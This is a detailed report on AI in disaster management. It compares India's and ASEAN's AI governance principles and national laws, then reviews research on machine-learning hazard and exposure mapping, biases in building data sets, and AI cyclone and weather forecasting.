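India's electronics and information technology ministry, MeitY, set up a drafting committee in July 2025 and published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* that November. According to PIB, the government's press office, the committee was to draw on existing laws, developments abroad and public comments. The guidelines' seven principles, or "sutras", apply "across all sectors", which must include disaster management.

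According to the law firm JSA's briefing, *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), the committee developed the principles from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Most of them transfer easily to disaster management, since a villager and a borrower both want to know who is responsible for a decision about them. But a disaster agency that leaves people in the path of a flood often can't correct the mistake, whereas a bank can reconsider a loan it wrongly refused.

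The banking origin matters most for the third principle, "Innovation over Restraint". AZB & Partners (2025), another law firm, explains it as a preference for responsible innovation over caution. MeitY's wording applies this preference when all other things are equal, which is seldom the case in an evacuation. The government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, described India's guiding principle as "Do No Harm", according to Republic World's *India AI Governance Guidelines Issued for Safe, Responsible AI Use Across Sectors*. The two principles can conflict. An official with a promising but lightly tested landslide model could cite "Innovation over Restraint" to justify using it before the monsoon, or "Do No Harm" to justify waiting another year.

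India has no equivalent of ASEAN's risk matrix or its three levels of human involvement. Human oversight comes under the principle "People First". The committee recommended developing a risk framework suited to India and based on evidence of actual harm. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents and graded liability that depends on an organisation's role and the level of risk. New bodies are to help carry this out, including an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute, whose tasks include work on risk and incident reporting, according to BestMediaInfo's *MeitY's new AI Governance guidelines set seven sutras and a six-pillar framework*.

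The committee saw no need for a separate AI law for the time being. The ministry's senior civil servant said the focus was on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI mission*. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, maintained that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted use of high-risk AI, the Indian news agency ANI reported. But the guidelines are voluntary, so only some other law could stop a disaster agency from using a dangerous system.

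India also led the most recent international text on the subject, the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed at the AI Impact Summit. The declaration supports secure and trustworthy AI and wider access to the technology. One of its initiatives, the Trusted AI Commons, is a shared collection of testing tools and good practice that could save a small disaster agency some work. The declaration is not binding and does not specify how accurate a warning system must be.

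### The two lists compared

The table matches the principles by subject. The last column is an interpretation of what each pair would mean in disaster work.

| Subject | ASEAN, 2024 and 2025 | India, 2025 | In disaster work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Transparency and Explainability | Understandable by Design | People learn that AI helped produce a warning, and officers can see why |
| Fairness | Fairness and Equity | Fairness & Equity | Poor or remote villages do not get worse forecasts because they have less data |
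| Safety | Security and Safety; Robustness and Reliability | Safety, Resilience & Sustainability | The system copes with a broken gauge, a power cut or a cyberattack |
| People | Human-centricity | People First | The system serves residents, and officials keep control of it |
| Responsibility | Accountability and Integrity | Accountability | A named organisation answers for errors |
| Personal data | Privacy and Data Governance | No separate principle | Phone locations collected for a rescue are not put to other uses |
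| Trust | An aim of all seven principles | Trust is the Foundation | Residents believe the next warning too |
| Innovation | No separate principle | Innovation over Restraint | Agencies may try new tools sooner |

The lists largely agree on five of the eight subjects, so India and ASEAN could write a common text on AI in disaster management without much argument about values. A joint checklist would probably fail over details, such as how many past floods a model must predict correctly before anyone relies on it.

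India and ASEAN differ over innovation partly in how they present it, because ASEAN wants innovation too. ASEAN's 2025 extension is meant to balance economic growth, innovation, safety and harmonised rules, but no ASEAN principle ranks innovation above caution. India has no privacy principle, but it does have a data protection law. A later section covers how such laws apply after a disaster. India includes environmental sustainability in a principle, while ASEAN covers energy use in its practical advice.

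Neither list has a principle for emergencies. This is a gap because several of the principles are harder to follow in an emergency, when there is less time to explain a recommendation or consult the people it affects. An agency might reasonably explain less during a flood and more afterwards, but it would have to work out that rule itself.

### What "in accordance with national laws" adds

Because the AI clause is subject to national law, officials in a country with an AI law must follow that law when they carry out the clause. In a country without one, the relevant laws are those on disasters, data and public administration, most of which predate modern AI. The Philippines' 2010 disaster law, for example, has local disaster councils recommend evacuations, including forced ones, so an AI system used there would advise a council whose own role is partly advisory.

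Vietnam has the strictest rules of the seven countries compared here. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence, passed in December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems are those that could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, public interests or national security. They must be checked against the legal requirements before use. Those responsible for them must also manage risks, keep technical records, make human intervention possible and report serious incidents.

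Under this definition, software that advises on evacuations would probably count as high-risk, though the government decides which systems are on the official list. Systems already in use when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance. A flood model already running in Vietnam before March 2026 may not have to meet the new requirements until March 2027, after the 2026 typhoon season.

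The next table shows the position in early 2026. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand were then preparing new rules and may have adopted some before the Manila summit.

| Country | Binding | Voluntary | Draft or bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | General AI law, in force since March 2026 | Ethical guidance alongside the law | Detailed rules under the law |
| India | No general AI law; labelling rules for AI-made content online since February 2026 | National guidelines, 2025 | None planned for the time being |
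| Singapore | No general AI law; narrower rules, such as a ban on some election deepfakes | Model framework since 2019, later extended to generative AI and AI agents | None announced |
| Malaysia | No general AI law | National guidelines, 2024 | AI bill in preparation |
| Indonesia | No general AI law | Ministerial circular on AI ethics, 2023 | Presidential regulations on AI ethics and a national roadmap |
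| Philippines | No general AI law | National AI strategy | Several bills in Congress |
| Thailand | No general AI law | Guidelines from a state agency | Draft law, open for comment in 2025 |

Heidi Mah, a consultant in Singapore, attributes the light touch of ASEAN's guide to differences like these. She says in CDOTrends' *Can AI Be Good?* that some member states prefer to let the market lead, while others prefer to "regulate AI from the outset".

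As a result, protection is uneven. Suppose an Indian company sells the same evacuation software to agencies in Vietnam and the Philippines. In Vietnam, the software would probably need a formal assessment and technical records. In the Philippines, no general AI law required either as of early 2026, but the agency could ask for a copy of the records prepared for Vietnam. Such requests might spread good practice faster than another regional guideline, provided the company has no right to keep the records secret.

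### An example: which villages should leave?

In an invented example, a river valley has forty villages, enough buses to evacuate ten of them before dark, and heavy rain forecast for the night. The provincial disaster agency has an AI system that combines the rain forecast with river levels, ground height, roads and population. Every hour it ranks the villages by how urgently people should leave. Provincial officials often have to decide which villages to evacuate first without any AI.

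Under ASEAN's guide, the agency would begin months earlier by asking whether AI improves on the current method. If an experienced officer with a paper map chooses as well as the software, there is little reason to buy it. The agency would then assess the risk. A wrong ranking could cause deaths, which are irreversible, so the system is high-risk even if serious errors are rare. The safest reading of the guide is that a person must make the final decision, which is feasible with several hours available.

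The system may rank a village low simply because its stream has no gauge and few of its residents have phones, so little information comes from it. ASEAN warns of this kind of bias. The agency should check how well the system would have ranked different kinds of village in past floods. It should also test what happens when a gauge fails or sends nonsensical readings, and have the system flag uncertain rankings. A backup procedure is also necessary, even if it is only the officer with the map.

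On the night, the officer needs to see the main reasons for each ranking, such as "river rising fast, only road floods first", so that she can compare them with what the village head is telling her by phone. The agency should tell residents that it uses AI and let people seriously affected by a decision ask for a human review. ASEAN sets no time limit for the review. A reply after three weeks may be good enough in a loan dispute, but a village that is tenth in line for a bus needs an answer within minutes.

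MeitY's guidelines lead to many of the same precautions, but in less detail. "People First" supports leaving the decision to the officer, "Fairness & Equity" supports checking the village without a gauge, and "Understandable by Design" requires an explanation that the officer can use. The agency would be expected to report a serious error to the proposed incident database. The guidelines contain no matrix for rating the risk and set no level of human control, so the agency would have to turn to existing law. This is chiefly India's Disaster Management Act of 2005, which gives district authorities wide emergency powers but contains no test for AI. "Innovation over Restraint" might encourage the agency to adopt the system sooner than an equally careful agency in Malaysia would.

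Neither guide specifies how cautious the system should be. If officials think that leaving people in a village that floods is 50 times as bad as evacuating them unnecessarily, they should evacuate whenever the chance of flooding is above about 2 per cent. If they think it is only ten times as bad, the threshold is about 10 per cent. The lower threshold saves more lives in the immediate flood, but in villages just above it, about 49 in 50 evacuations will be unnecessary, and people may stop believing the warnings. Choosing the threshold is an ethical decision, and if the agency doesn't make it openly, an engineer at the software company may make it by default.

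The shortage of buses also raises a question of fairness. Suppose one village has 600 residents, most of whom could walk to high ground in an hour, and another has 80, including the patients of a small clinic. If the buses can serve only one village, fairness could mean moving the most people or moving those who cannot save themselves. Both guides warn against discrimination, but that does not settle the choice. The provincial government could decide on an order of priority before the rainy season, preferably after asking the villages, since the joint statement separately promises to involve older people and people with disabilities in preparing for disasters.

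The guides also set no minimum accuracy for the rankings and do not cover cases in which the officer overrules the system and turns out to be wrong. If she expects blame only when she departs from the AI's list, she will tend to follow it, and her role as the human in the loop will become a formality. A later section discusses who is legally liable in such cases.

### Voluntary rules for life-and-death decisions

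Supporters of voluntary rules point to the differences between countries in the region. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs argues that guidance in place of regulation "strikes a healthy balance" where many markets are at an early digital stage. A disaster agency in Laos or Timor-Leste has far fewer engineers than one in Singapore. If the law required both to pass the same audit, the smaller agency might give up a flood model that would have saved lives. Delay also harms people, though they are harder to count than those harmed by a faulty system.

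Flexible rules are also easier to update. ASEAN extended its guide to generative AI in less than a year, while parliaments often take longer to pass a single bill. The European Union has the best-known binding law, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the law's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

Critics can point to the same European law. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts its compliance duties and enforcement with Southeast Asia's entirely voluntary approach. The European list of high-risk uses includes systems that set priorities in dispatching emergency services. Software that prioritizes where to send fire engines has much in common with software that does the same for buses. European agencies will have to document and test such systems, while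 doing so is optional in most of ASEAN.

The stronger objection is that a disaster agency has less reason than a company to follow voluntary rules. ASEAN presents its guide as a way to win the trust of customers and the public. That gives a ride-hailing company a reason to follow it, because dissatisfied customers can switch to another app. Villagers cannot switch to another disaster agency, and they may never learn that AI ranked their village eleventh when only the first ten got buses. Public anger after a disaster does put pressure on governments, but too late to help the people who died in it.

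The argument for flexibility is convincing for flood maps and research projects, because experts have time to find errors and an audit could cost more than it is worth. For systems that influence who evacuates, the critics have the better case, at least on a few minimum requirements. Someone other than the developer should test the system on past disasters, the agency should publish the results, and a named official should have the authority and time to reject a recommendation.

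A disaster agency could impose these requirements without waiting for an AI law. ASEAN's guide already advises deployers to require developers, by contract, to supply information about a system's data, safeguards and development. The agency could demand the test results in the same contract and refuse to pay without them. It could put the official's authority into its standing orders, which its own staff must follow. These requirements would then be binding even in countries where the guide is voluntary.

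## How does AI help assess disaster risk before anything happens?

Disaster specialists usually define risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is how likely a damaging event is and how strong it would be. Exposure is who and what it could hit, and vulnerability is how badly it would affect them. Because the three are multiplied, risk is zero if any one of them is zero, so an unstable slope above an empty valley is a hazard but puts nobody at risk. An error in any one of them also carries through to the result.

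Machine learning now helps estimate hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For hazard, researchers fit models to past floods and landslides and rank places by how prone they are to another. For exposure, image-recognition models trace buildings in satellite images, and other programs spread census totals over the built-up areas to estimate how many people live in each grid square. For vulnerability, researchers fit models to household surveys, then use satellite images and phone-network data to estimate how poor people are in places the surveys didn't cover. Such estimates fill a gap because, as *From Footprints to Functions* points out, most countries have no open register of buildings, and even official registers are often out of date.

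### The expected loss from a flood

Suppose a river town has 10,000 houses, each worth 20,000 US dollars, on its flood plain. Every year there is a 1 per cent chance of a flood that reaches all of them and destroys a quarter of their value. Together the houses are worth 200 million dollars, so the flood would cost 50 million. Multiplying that by the 1 per cent chance gives an expected loss of 500,000 dollars a year. In most years the town loses nothing, but a finance ministry can compare this average loss with the cost of preventing the flood.

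If the building map misses 3,000 of the houses, the same calculation gives 350,000 dollars a year. If an embankment that would stop the flood costs 400,000 dollars a year to build and maintain, the ministry would reject it based on the incomplete map but approve it based on the complete one.

A real assessment repeats the calculation for floods of several sizes and adds up the results. It also requires details about the buildings, not only their number. The GEM Foundation's *Global Exposure Model*, a worldwide collection of building data, includes the number of occupants, the average replacement cost and the features that affect how likely a building is to be damaged.

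Even with a complete map, an expected loss in dollars gives little weight to poor people. If the 3,000 missing houses were shacks worth 2,000 dollars each, they would add only 15,000 dollars a year to the total, even though the same number of families would be flooded. An agency that takes the fairness principles in the ASEAN and Indian guidelines seriously would have to count people as well as property.

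### How researchers make a landslide map

Susceptibility maps rank places by how prone they are to floods or landslides. They describe only part of the hazard because they usually omit flood depth and the yearly probability needed for the calculation above.

In *Comparing Five Machine Learning Approaches for Local-Scale Landslide Susceptibility Mapping*, Dao, Phan and Nguyen (2026) mapped landslide susceptibility in Vietnam's Huoi Reng watershed, about 144 square kilometres of steep hills near the border with Laos. They divided the area into 30-metre squares and recorded 16 features of each. Six describe the terrain, such as elevation and slope, and five describe the rock and groundwater. Three come from a satellite image and measure vegetation, moisture and bare soil. The last two are land use and average yearly rainfall.

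For training, the researchers used 274 landslides from before 2023. They collected 3,714 squares, about half from these landslides and half from random spots at least 90 metres from any known landslide. They fitted five kinds of model, and the two best were based on random forests. A random forest consists of many decision trees, in this case 100, and each tree is a series of questions such as "is the slope steeper than 30 degrees?" Each tree is built from a different random sample of the data, and the forest averages their answers into a score between 0 and 1.

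The researchers split the squares into five geographical blocks, trained each model on four blocks and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every block had served as the test. The best model had an average AUC (area under the curve) of 0.81. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen landslide square above a randomly chosen square without one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The best model's AUC ranged from 0.74 in the hardest block to 0.88 in the easiest. With the usual cut-off score of 0.5, it identified 68 per cent of the landslide squares.

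Dao and colleagues also checked the maps against 45 landslides recorded in 2024 and 2025. The plain random forest rated just under 10 per cent of the watershed as high or very high risk, and that area contained about 62 per cent of the later landslides by the study's measure. A road crew that inspected only those slopes would find about six times as many landslides as in an equal area chosen at random, but would still miss nearly two in five.

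This second check may overstate the map's accuracy. The satellite image dates from March 2025, almost a year after the researchers mapped 39 of the 45 landslides. A fresh landslide leaves bare soil, so the image may have shown traces of the landslides the map was supposed to predict.

The researchers recommend using the map to decide which slopes to inspect first, but advise against using it to make numerical predictions of risk. Because the map uses average rainfall, it also cannot show when a slope will fail; that requires forecasting.

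### Why a high score can mislead

In an earlier version of the Vietnamese study, the researchers had split the squares at random, and the models scored higher because each landslide in this data set covers about seven squares on average. A random split puts some of those squares in the training data and others in the test data, so the model is tested on slopes it was in effect trained on. Even squares from different landslides tend to share the same rock, rainfall and vegetation if they are close together. Officials need to know how well the model predicts landslides in a valley with no recorded ones, and a random split does not test that.

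Kumar and colleagues measured the difference in southern Peru, using 1,460 landslides and seven kinds of model. Random splits gave results 6 to 18 per cent higher than geographical ones, according to their paper *Random Cross-Validation Produces Biased Assessment of Machine Learning Performance* (2025). Random splits also exaggerated the value of more data. With ten times as much training data, the AUC of one simple method rose from 0.83 to 0.90 in the random test, but only from 0.80 to 0.83 in the geographical test. An agency that relied on the random test might pay for thousands of extra samples from the same few valleys and gain little.

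Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that geographical tests can also be too harsh if the test area differs from everything in the training data. But they are better when an agency wants to use a map beyond the places where people recorded past disasters. *Benchmarking data handling strategies for landslide susceptibility modeling using random forest workflows* tried 24 variants on 743 landslides that a tropical cyclone triggered in Pacitan, on the Indonesian island of Java, in 2017, and also favoured geographical tests.

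A good AUC from a geographical test doesn't show how many dangerous places a map will miss. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids*, mapped flash-flood susceptibility in Himachal Pradesh, an Indian state in the Himalayas where the 2023 monsoon killed 404 people. They identified past floods mainly from radar satellite images and used 12 features of the land and climate. Two of their models had almost the same AUC, 0.880 and 0.881, but at the usual cut-off the first found 95 per cent of the flood locations and the second only 45 per cent. The first also wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the dry locations, compared with 5 per cent for the second.

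AUC does not show this difference because it measures only how well a model ranks places, whatever the cut-off. When the researchers tested the second model on the floods of 2023, it had an AUC of 0.89 but missed half of the flooded locations. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the misses to about 28 per cent but caused more false alarms. An agency that buys such a map should ask what share of past floods the map missed at the cut-off officials will use.

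The same study also includes a more ambitious model that links 460 small river catchments so that conditions upstream affect the estimate downstream. This approach makes physical sense, and the model reached an AUC of 0.98. That result isn't directly comparable with the others, because the model rates whole catchments and counts a catchment as flooded if it contains a single flood point. Sharma and Sharma did not test this model on the 2023 floods. They also gave their predictions margins of uncertainty meant to be right 90 per cent of the time. On the 2023 data, the margins were right 96 per cent of the time in low-susceptibility areas but only 45 to 59 per cent in the two highest susceptibility classes, where officials would rely on them most.

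### From dangerous places to people at risk

Adding data on people and buildings to a susceptibility map can change which areas take priority. Mundayatt, Anil and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale*, did this for floods and landslides in Nepal and the Indian state of Kerala. They measured exposure by combining population, built-up area and road density. They measured vulnerability using the share of children and older people, the travel time to the nearest clinic or hospital, and an index of deprivation. They then multiplied susceptibility, exposure and vulnerability for each grid square.

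The resulting risk maps had little in common with the susceptibility maps, with agreement staying below 0.35 on a scale where 1 means identical. In Nepal, the susceptibility maps marked large parts of the hills and mountains as prone to landslides, but nearly 60 per cent of the country had low risk from both hazards. Most higher-risk areas were in the southern lowlands and some central valleys. An agency that allocated money based on susceptibility alone would protect many slopes with few people below them.

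The choice of training data also mattered. The researchers trained the models once on areas that could cross the boundaries between ecological zones and once separately within each zone. The two resulting risk maps put only 52 per cent of Kerala in the same class, and 71 per cent of Nepal. Kerala's government could therefore get different priorities for about half the state, depending on how the models were trained. The landslide models for Nepal had average AUCs of only 0.64 and 0.56, not much better than chance (0.5), but the finished map looks equally precise everywhere.

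Mundayatt and colleagues set population, buildings or roads to zero where their data showed none. This is reasonable for a forest, but a village missing from all three data sets is assigned zero exposure and therefore zero risk, however unstable the slope above it.

### Which buildings and people the maps miss

Such omissions are more common in some data sets than in others. *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026), a study for the World Bank, tested seven data sets against more carefully checked maps of 135 areas, many of them in poorer countries. Three of the data sets outline individual buildings. The table gives the result for the median area.

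| Data set | Real buildings found | Mapped buildings that match a real one | Error in total building area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overture Maps | 93% | 72% | 9% too high |
| Global Building Atlas | 72% | 53% | 12% too high |
| 3D-GloBFP | 45% | 46% | 4.5% too low |

In most areas, an outline had to overlap the real building by at least half to count as a match, so a house drawn a few metres out of place could count as missed. 3D-GloBFP, in the last row, failed to match more than half of the real buildings but came closest to the correct total area, because its false buildings roughly made up for the missing ones. It may be good enough to estimate losses for a whole province, but it is not good enough to decide which houses stand on the flood plain.

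The other four products, which map built-up areas on a grid, were least accurate where there were fewer than 20 buildings per square kilometre and most accurate where there were more than 300, so a scattered hill village is more likely to be mapped wrongly than a town. In the three outline products, the false buildings tended to be small. Balogun and colleagues left out everything under 20 square metres to avoid errors in drawing, so the results do not show how well any product captures the smallest shacks.

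In an earlier audit, *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024) tested whether four building data sets in Tanzania and the Philippines, including Google's and Microsoft's, were as likely to include a real building in a poor area as in a rich one. They made similar comparisons for population density, building size, and urban and rural areas. Accuracy in both countries was lower than they had expected. The largest disparity was between urban and rural areas. In Tanzania, the OpenStreetMap and Overture Maps data sets also showed sharp disparities by wealth and population density.

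These biases differed between the two countries and across the four data sets. This is a problem for ASEAN because a data set that passes an audit in the Philippines could still fail in Laos or Indonesia. It also means no single adjustment can correct for all of them.

Building data sometimes omits a whole community. *Narrowing the gap for city building height predictions* found that Microsoft's data omitted Mukuru, a large informal settlement in Nairobi, while Google's data included it and OpenStreetMap had part of it. In Kathmandu, the total building area differed by 52 per cent between the three sources. *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets*, by Sekara, Martini and colleagues, found similar disagreement among settlement maps from Google, Meta and Microsoft. A disaster agency that uses only one of these sources would have no way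 of noticing the problem.

A study of malaria control in Zambia, *Assessing the impact of building footprint dataset choice for health programme planning*, lists gaps in satellite coverage, old images, tree cover and software limits as causes of errors in building footprint data. It warns that crisp building outlines can create "an illusion of accuracy". Tree cover and old images are likely to cause problems in much of Southeast Asia too, where many villages stand under palms and cities grow quickly.

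Vulnerability data also have gaps. *From Bias to Accountability* (2025), a review of audits of geographic AI, reports that analysts misclassify 26 per cent of houses when they label every wall as either brick or concrete, because people also build with other materials. A flood model then predicts the wrong damage for those houses, and their owners may miss out on aid. In some places, the choice of material follows ethnicity or tradition, so this simplification can lead to unintended discrimination.

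### Local mapping, audits and field checks

The oldest way to add buildings missing from maps is to have people draw them. Volunteers do this for OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, and the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team organises campaigns in places where aid agencies need better maps. The results are useful but patchy. *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data* (Herfort et al., 2023) found that coverage still varied with region, income and population, in a more complicated pattern than a divide between rich and poor countries. Campaigns direct volunteers to particular places, often after a disaster has drawn attention there.

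Combining volunteers' maps with machine-traced buildings seems to work better than using either alone. Overture Maps, which combines them, found the most buildings in the World Bank comparison. But its lead is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because some of the reference maps came from the same volunteers whose work Overture includes.

Newer images help in places that are changing fast. When Balogun and colleagues compared reference data with the version of a settlement map from the same period, rather than the latest version, the map's score rose by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.35 in one area. Some of the apparent error was new construction. A disaster agency that plans this year's evacuation with a map from 2020 can have the opposite problem and miss buildings added since then.

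Audits are cheaper than new maps, and they help an agency choose between data sets. In the audit of Tanzania and the Philippines, OpenStreetMap and Google's data (limited to buildings detected with the highest confidence) had the best balance between missed and false buildings. Google's data was more consistent from place to place. An audit does not add missing houses to a map, so someone still has to pay for the mapping. Neither of Gevaert's studies measured whether better data changed who received protection.

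The Asian Disaster Preparedness Center, Laos's meteorological department and several partners have already validated flood susceptibility and vulnerability data in the southern province of Attapeu, according to PreventionWeb's *Flood and vulnerability map validation efforts in Lao PDR*. The department's involvement matters because its staff will still be there to update the maps after the project ends.

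Almost any disaster agency can check its map with a small survey. In the earlier river town example, staff could pick 50 grid squares at random, count the houses on foot and compare the count with the map. If the map showed 70 houses for every 100 they counted, they could divide the estimate of 350,000 dollars by 0.7 to get the correct 500,000. They would then know that the embankment was worth building, but not where to build it. Scaling up the total spreads the missing houses evenly across the town, when most of them might belong to one unmapped settlement by the river. To find that settlement, the agency would have to map it, preferably with the help of the people who live there.

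## How well does AI forecast hazards and warn people?

A susceptibility map can show that a valley is prone to floods, but not when one will come. Early warning, the second use in the AI clause, depends on that timing. AI has improved forecasting the most, especially for the paths of cyclones. It forecasts the strength of storms less well, and it has not made earthquakes predictable. The decision to warn and the delivery of warnings have changed much less.

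### How an AI model forecasts the weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture between them. It advances a few minutes at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes a supercomputer well over a thousand steps.

Engineers usually train an AI weather model on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid, instead of writing those equations down. The usual one is ERA5, in which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combined old observations with a physics-based model to estimate the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. The engineers give the AI model the weather at one moment and compare its prediction for a few hours later with ERA5. They adjust the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, to reduce the error slightly, and repeat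 this over decades of weather. To forecast further ahead, they feed each prediction back in as the next starting point.

GraphCast, a 2023 weather model from Google DeepMind, beat ECMWF's main single forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures in DeepMind's tests. DeepMind trained it on weather data from 1979 to 2017. The model uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead. It repeats this step forty times to make a ten-day forecast, which takes about a minute on one specialised chip.

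GraphCast gives only one forecast, which is a problem when a cyclone could take more than one path. Suppose a storm is equally likely to turn north or carry straight on. If the model predicts a strong storm on the wrong path, training penalises it twice, for the winds it put in the wrong place and for the winds it missed. Predicting a weak storm spread across both paths gives a smaller average error. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) found signs of this in experiments with an idealised vortex, and concluded that training may favour storms that weaken.

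GenCast, DeepMind's model from 2024, produces many forecasts. It starts each one from random noise and turns it, step by step, into a plausible state of the atmosphere twelve hours later. Fifty forecasts make up an ensemble. If 15 of the 50 show a storm crossing a province, a forecaster can put the chance of that at about 30 per cent. This estimate is right only if the ensemble is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.

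AI models still depend on physics-based ones. ERA5 comes partly from a physics-based model, and most AI forecasts start from an analysis of current weather that a conventional forecasting centre builds from satellite, balloon and ground-station observations. Sharing these observations between countries therefore matters for AI too.

The workings of AI weather models are also harder to inspect. Avantika Gori, an engineer quoted in Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, says "we don't always have visibility into how they generate their predictions". Under India's guidelines, AI should be "Understandable by Design", and these models can meet that standard only indirectly, through published tests of how often they are right.

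### Cyclone tracks and cyclone winds

*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* found that early AI models had track errors comparable to those of official American forecasts. However, the models' errors in wind strength were much larger than the official ones at every lead time from 12 hours to seven days.

DeepMind then trained a model directly on cyclones, using nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the observed records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind structure were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its three-day errors were around 100 kilometres in position and 11 knots (20 km/h) in wind speed. Google DeepMind (2025) had announced a larger gain for tracks, a day and a half, when it launched an experimental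 version. The company estimates that a gain of about a day would usually take roughly a decade. With an extra day, a coastal hospital can move its patients in daylight and before the roads fill up.

The 2025 hurricane season tested AI models outside the laboratory. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an article by the Miami television station Local 10, reports that DeepMind's model did better than all the others. ECMWF's AI model also had smaller track errors than the official American forecasts, but showed no skill in forecasting intensity. A weather service's results could therefore depend on which AI model it buys.

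The most thorough comparison so far is *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues at INRIA, a French research institute, and the insurer AXA. They tested three AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones of hurricane strength, measuring how much probability each ensemble gave to the place where the storm actually went. Measuring only the distance between the average forecast and the storm can mislead, because the average can fall between two clusters of possible paths, where hardly any forecast puts the storm. On the probability score, DeepMind's newest general model, FGN, beat the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms that qualified in 2025, and an updated GenCast beat it for 78 per cent.

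Both AI models also placed the area of strongest wind more accurately, but they underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect a lingering influence of ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds. DeepMind's cyclone model did better on intensity, which fits this explanation, because it also learned from observed wind speeds and the general model in the French test probably did not. DeepMind has released both the cyclone model and the general model. A weather service that uses the general model and reads wind speeds off the map may well understate a storm's strength in its warnings.

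The most dangerous errors concern rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 55 km/h within a day, because people expecting a moderate storm may wake up to a severe one. *TCBench* (2026), a public set of tests for cyclone forecasts, found that most global models, both AI and physics-based, had little or no ability to forecast these events. The exceptions included AI models whose output the researchers had corrected afterwards. In the eastern North Pacific in 2025, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center detected more cases of rapid intensification than the models they consulted.

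### The western Pacific and the Bay of Bengal

Most of these results are global or American, while the storms that matter for the joint statement come from the western Pacific and the Bay of Bengal. For the Pacific, *One2N* (2026) describes an AI model with a much finer grid than usual and compares it with Pangu-Weather, an early model from Huawei. Seven days ahead, Pangu-Weather misplaced two typhoons of 2023, Haikui and Bolaven, by more than 2,300 kilometres each, while One2N's errors were 196 and 424 kilometres. Across 84 cyclones worldwide, the median seven-day error was 339 kilometres for One2N and 1,025 kilometres for Pangu-Weather. However, Pangu-Weather is now a weak baseline, and the test did not include DeepMind's latest models. An error of 339 kilometres is small enough for a province to check its fuel and shelters a week ahead, but too large for it to decide which towns to evacuate.

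In the Bay of Bengal, a storm can form and reach land within a few days, so forecasters have less time to correct a bad forecast. *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, looked at Cyclone Yaas, which struck the Indian state of Odisha in 2021. A week ahead, the predicted paths were up to 10 degrees of latitude (about 1,100 kilometres) apart. Four days ahead, almost all the models predicted that the storm would land in Odisha.

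AI models trained on Indian data can still misplace storms. *Development of a Data-driven weather forecasting system over India* (2025) reports an average track error of 132 kilometres for a model built on an Indian reanalysis. The reanalysis placed storms about 77 kilometres from their observed positions, so part of the error was already in the training data.

For comparison, the India Meteorological Department (IMD) had an average three-day track error of 154 kilometres between 2020 and 2024, according to the Ministry of Earth Sciences' *Early Warnings by IMD* (2026). The report gives a three-day error of only 60 kilometres for Cyclone Ditwah in November 2025, but one storm is little evidence of how accurate the next forecast will be. People made these official forecasts with the help of several models, satellites, radar and ocean buoys. The ministry also reports a four-day wind error of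 0.0 km/h for Ditwah, which probably means that there were very few four-day forecasts to check.

In tropical storms, rain often does more damage than wind. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) tested Laxmi, a model trained on satellite observations of rain, on ten Indian storms. The paper compared the forecast chance of heavy rain with the rain that fell. At thresholds of 50 and 100 millimetres, Laxmi was best in 12 of 20 comparisons, and ECMWF's AI model and conventional model were best in four each. At 250 millimetres, which can wash villages away, Laxmi and the conventional model were best in five each.

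### A surprise in the week of the summit

While the leaders met in Manila, a cyclone was moving towards India's east coast. On 14 November, the India Meteorological Department (2026) forecast that a low-pressure area would become a cyclonic storm around the evening of the 16th. By that day it had become one, named Akvan. The forecast of its path was less accurate. The table compares the IMD's predictions, from The New Indian Express' *Cyclone Akvan likely to intensify into very severe storm* (2026) and two reports in the magazine *Down To Earth*, with what happened.

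| Forecast issued | Expected landfall | Sustained wind at landfall |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Nellore to Tuni, Andhra Pradesh | 120–130 km/h |
| Morning of 18 November | Nellore to Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh | 100–110 km/h |
| 11.30 am, 18 November | Narsapur, Andhra Pradesh, to Puri, Odisha | 90–100 km/h |
| **What happened on 20 November** | Near Gopalpur, Odisha | 70–80 km/h |

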